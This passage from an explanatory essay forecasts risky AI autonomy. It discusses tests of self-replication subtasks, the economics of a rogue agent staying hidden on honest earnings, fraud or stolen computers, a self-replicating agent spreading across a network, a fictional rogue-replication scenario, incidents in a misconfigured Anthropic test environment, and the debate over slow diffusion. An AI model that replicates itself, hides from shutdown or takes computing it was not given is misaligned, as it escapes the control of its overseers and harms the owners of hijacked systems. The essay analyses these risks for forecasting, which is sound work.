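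Agents have become much more capable since METR's analysis. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an agent would need to do to replicate on its own, such as obtaining resources and copying itself to new computers. The models couldn't yet replicate on their own, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. The longest time horizon METR has measured has since grown from about an hour to 27 hours.

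Lower running costs help a rogue agent less than they seem to. An agent that costs 3% of what a person would charge could earn 33 times its running cost from honest work only if it could charge as much as a person. Competition would push the price down towards the running cost, because customers could rent the same agent, or a better one, from an AI company. The rogue agent would also have to pay to stay hidden, so honest work would probably leave it with too thin a margin to survive even occasional shutdowns.

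Fraud and stolen computing could be more profitable. Import AI describes research on a self-replicating agent that spread across a network. Individual attempts often failed, but the agent kept going because many copies were working at once. An agent running on stolen computers pays no rent, but the owners have a strong reason to remove it. A large population of copies would also be easier to find than a small one, and hosting companies can check who is paying them.

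In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario based on *AI 2027*, the first rogue agents emerge in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November. Nothing on that scale had been reported by early December. The scenario may have overestimated how capable the agents would be and how well they would earn money or avoid shutdown.

### Does slow diffusion limit the danger?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, however fast models improve. They think most of the risk, like most of the benefit, comes from deploying AI rather than developing it. If they are right, society would have time to notice problems and respond.

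They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work, they reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and experiences like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

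Critics reply that nothing forces every deployer to be so careful. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), points to a major social network that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then posted extremist and abusive messages for hours. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he doesn't accept that its risks are normal, because AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't expect.

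Replying to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. But their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. For biological weapons, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get.

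They therefore favour spending on resilience, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders, over restricting which models companies can release. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they think restrictions would gain little time.

If this reply is right, slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, and it may even help them. Suppose a new agent is good at finding security flaws. If criminals start using it after a month and a hospital needs two years to adopt the same agent for defence, the hospital is exposed for 23 months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that need better defences, and they doubt that the US government will act quickly.

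The diffusion argument is also weak for AI companies, since Anthropic's incidents happened in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with live internet access is already a deployment. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues for limits outside the AI system, which it can't escape by improving itself, and says that control doesn't seem particularly hard. Isolating a test from the internet is one such limit. But one misconfigured test environment removed it, and Anthropic took months to find one of the incidents.

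They concede in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. METR's findings fall well short of showing that it has, because people at Anthropic still direct the research. But the findings make it riskier to assume that society will have decades to respond. The case for slow diffusion is strongest for agents in hospitals, courts and banks, where deployers bear the consequences of mistakes and regulators can stop deployment.

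### Which measure suits which forecast

To warn about the worst case, forecasters should ask what agents can do on a large budget. A single well-funded deployer could cause a catastrophe, and a government or AI company can spend far more on a task than an ordinary firm would. Tests with low spending limits could lead forecasters to think a dangerous agent is years away when it already exists.

The difference can be large. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates what agents could do in March if they could spend as much as a person would cost. It puts their 50% time horizon on a class of easy-to-check software tasks between a month and several years. METR's estimate for the best model at about that time was 12 hours, roughly a fourteenth of a working month. Redwood calls its estimate tentative and expects a much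 shorter horizon at 90% reliability. A worst-case forecast can still use the 50% figure, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

To forecast how common incidents will be, a forecaster needs to know how many people find agents worth running. For each type of deployer,

incidents per year = unattended runs per year × chance of serious harm per run

The number of runs depends mainly on economic viability, and the number of incidents can rise even as agents become safer. If the chance of harm per run falls tenfold while the number of runs grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many incidents. An average across all deployers would also be misleading, because a few criminals could cause more harm than millions of careful users.

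| Deployer | What to measure | Signs that risky autonomy is near or growing |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | what its best internal models can do on a large budget | research speeds up without extra computing, and staff review a smaller share of agents' work |
| Criminal | expected takings, compared with running costs and the risk of arrest | thefts of model credits increase, and investigators find attacks with little human direction |
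| Individual who skips checking | price, ease of set-up and share of damage the user pays | more users let agents spend money or change files without asking |
| Self-sustaining agent | earnings, compared with computing costs and the rate of shutdowns | agents in isolated tests complete every step, from earning money to running a new copy |
| Ordinary firm | viability with all costs included | insurers remove their exclusions for AI, and firms stop reviewing important work |

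Outsiders can follow some of these signs through insurance policies, crime reports and usage records. They have the least information about AI companies, where the most capable agents run first. Forecasters who rely on public models will tend to predict that risky autonomy arrives inside these companies later than it does, by at least the months between a model's first internal use and its release.
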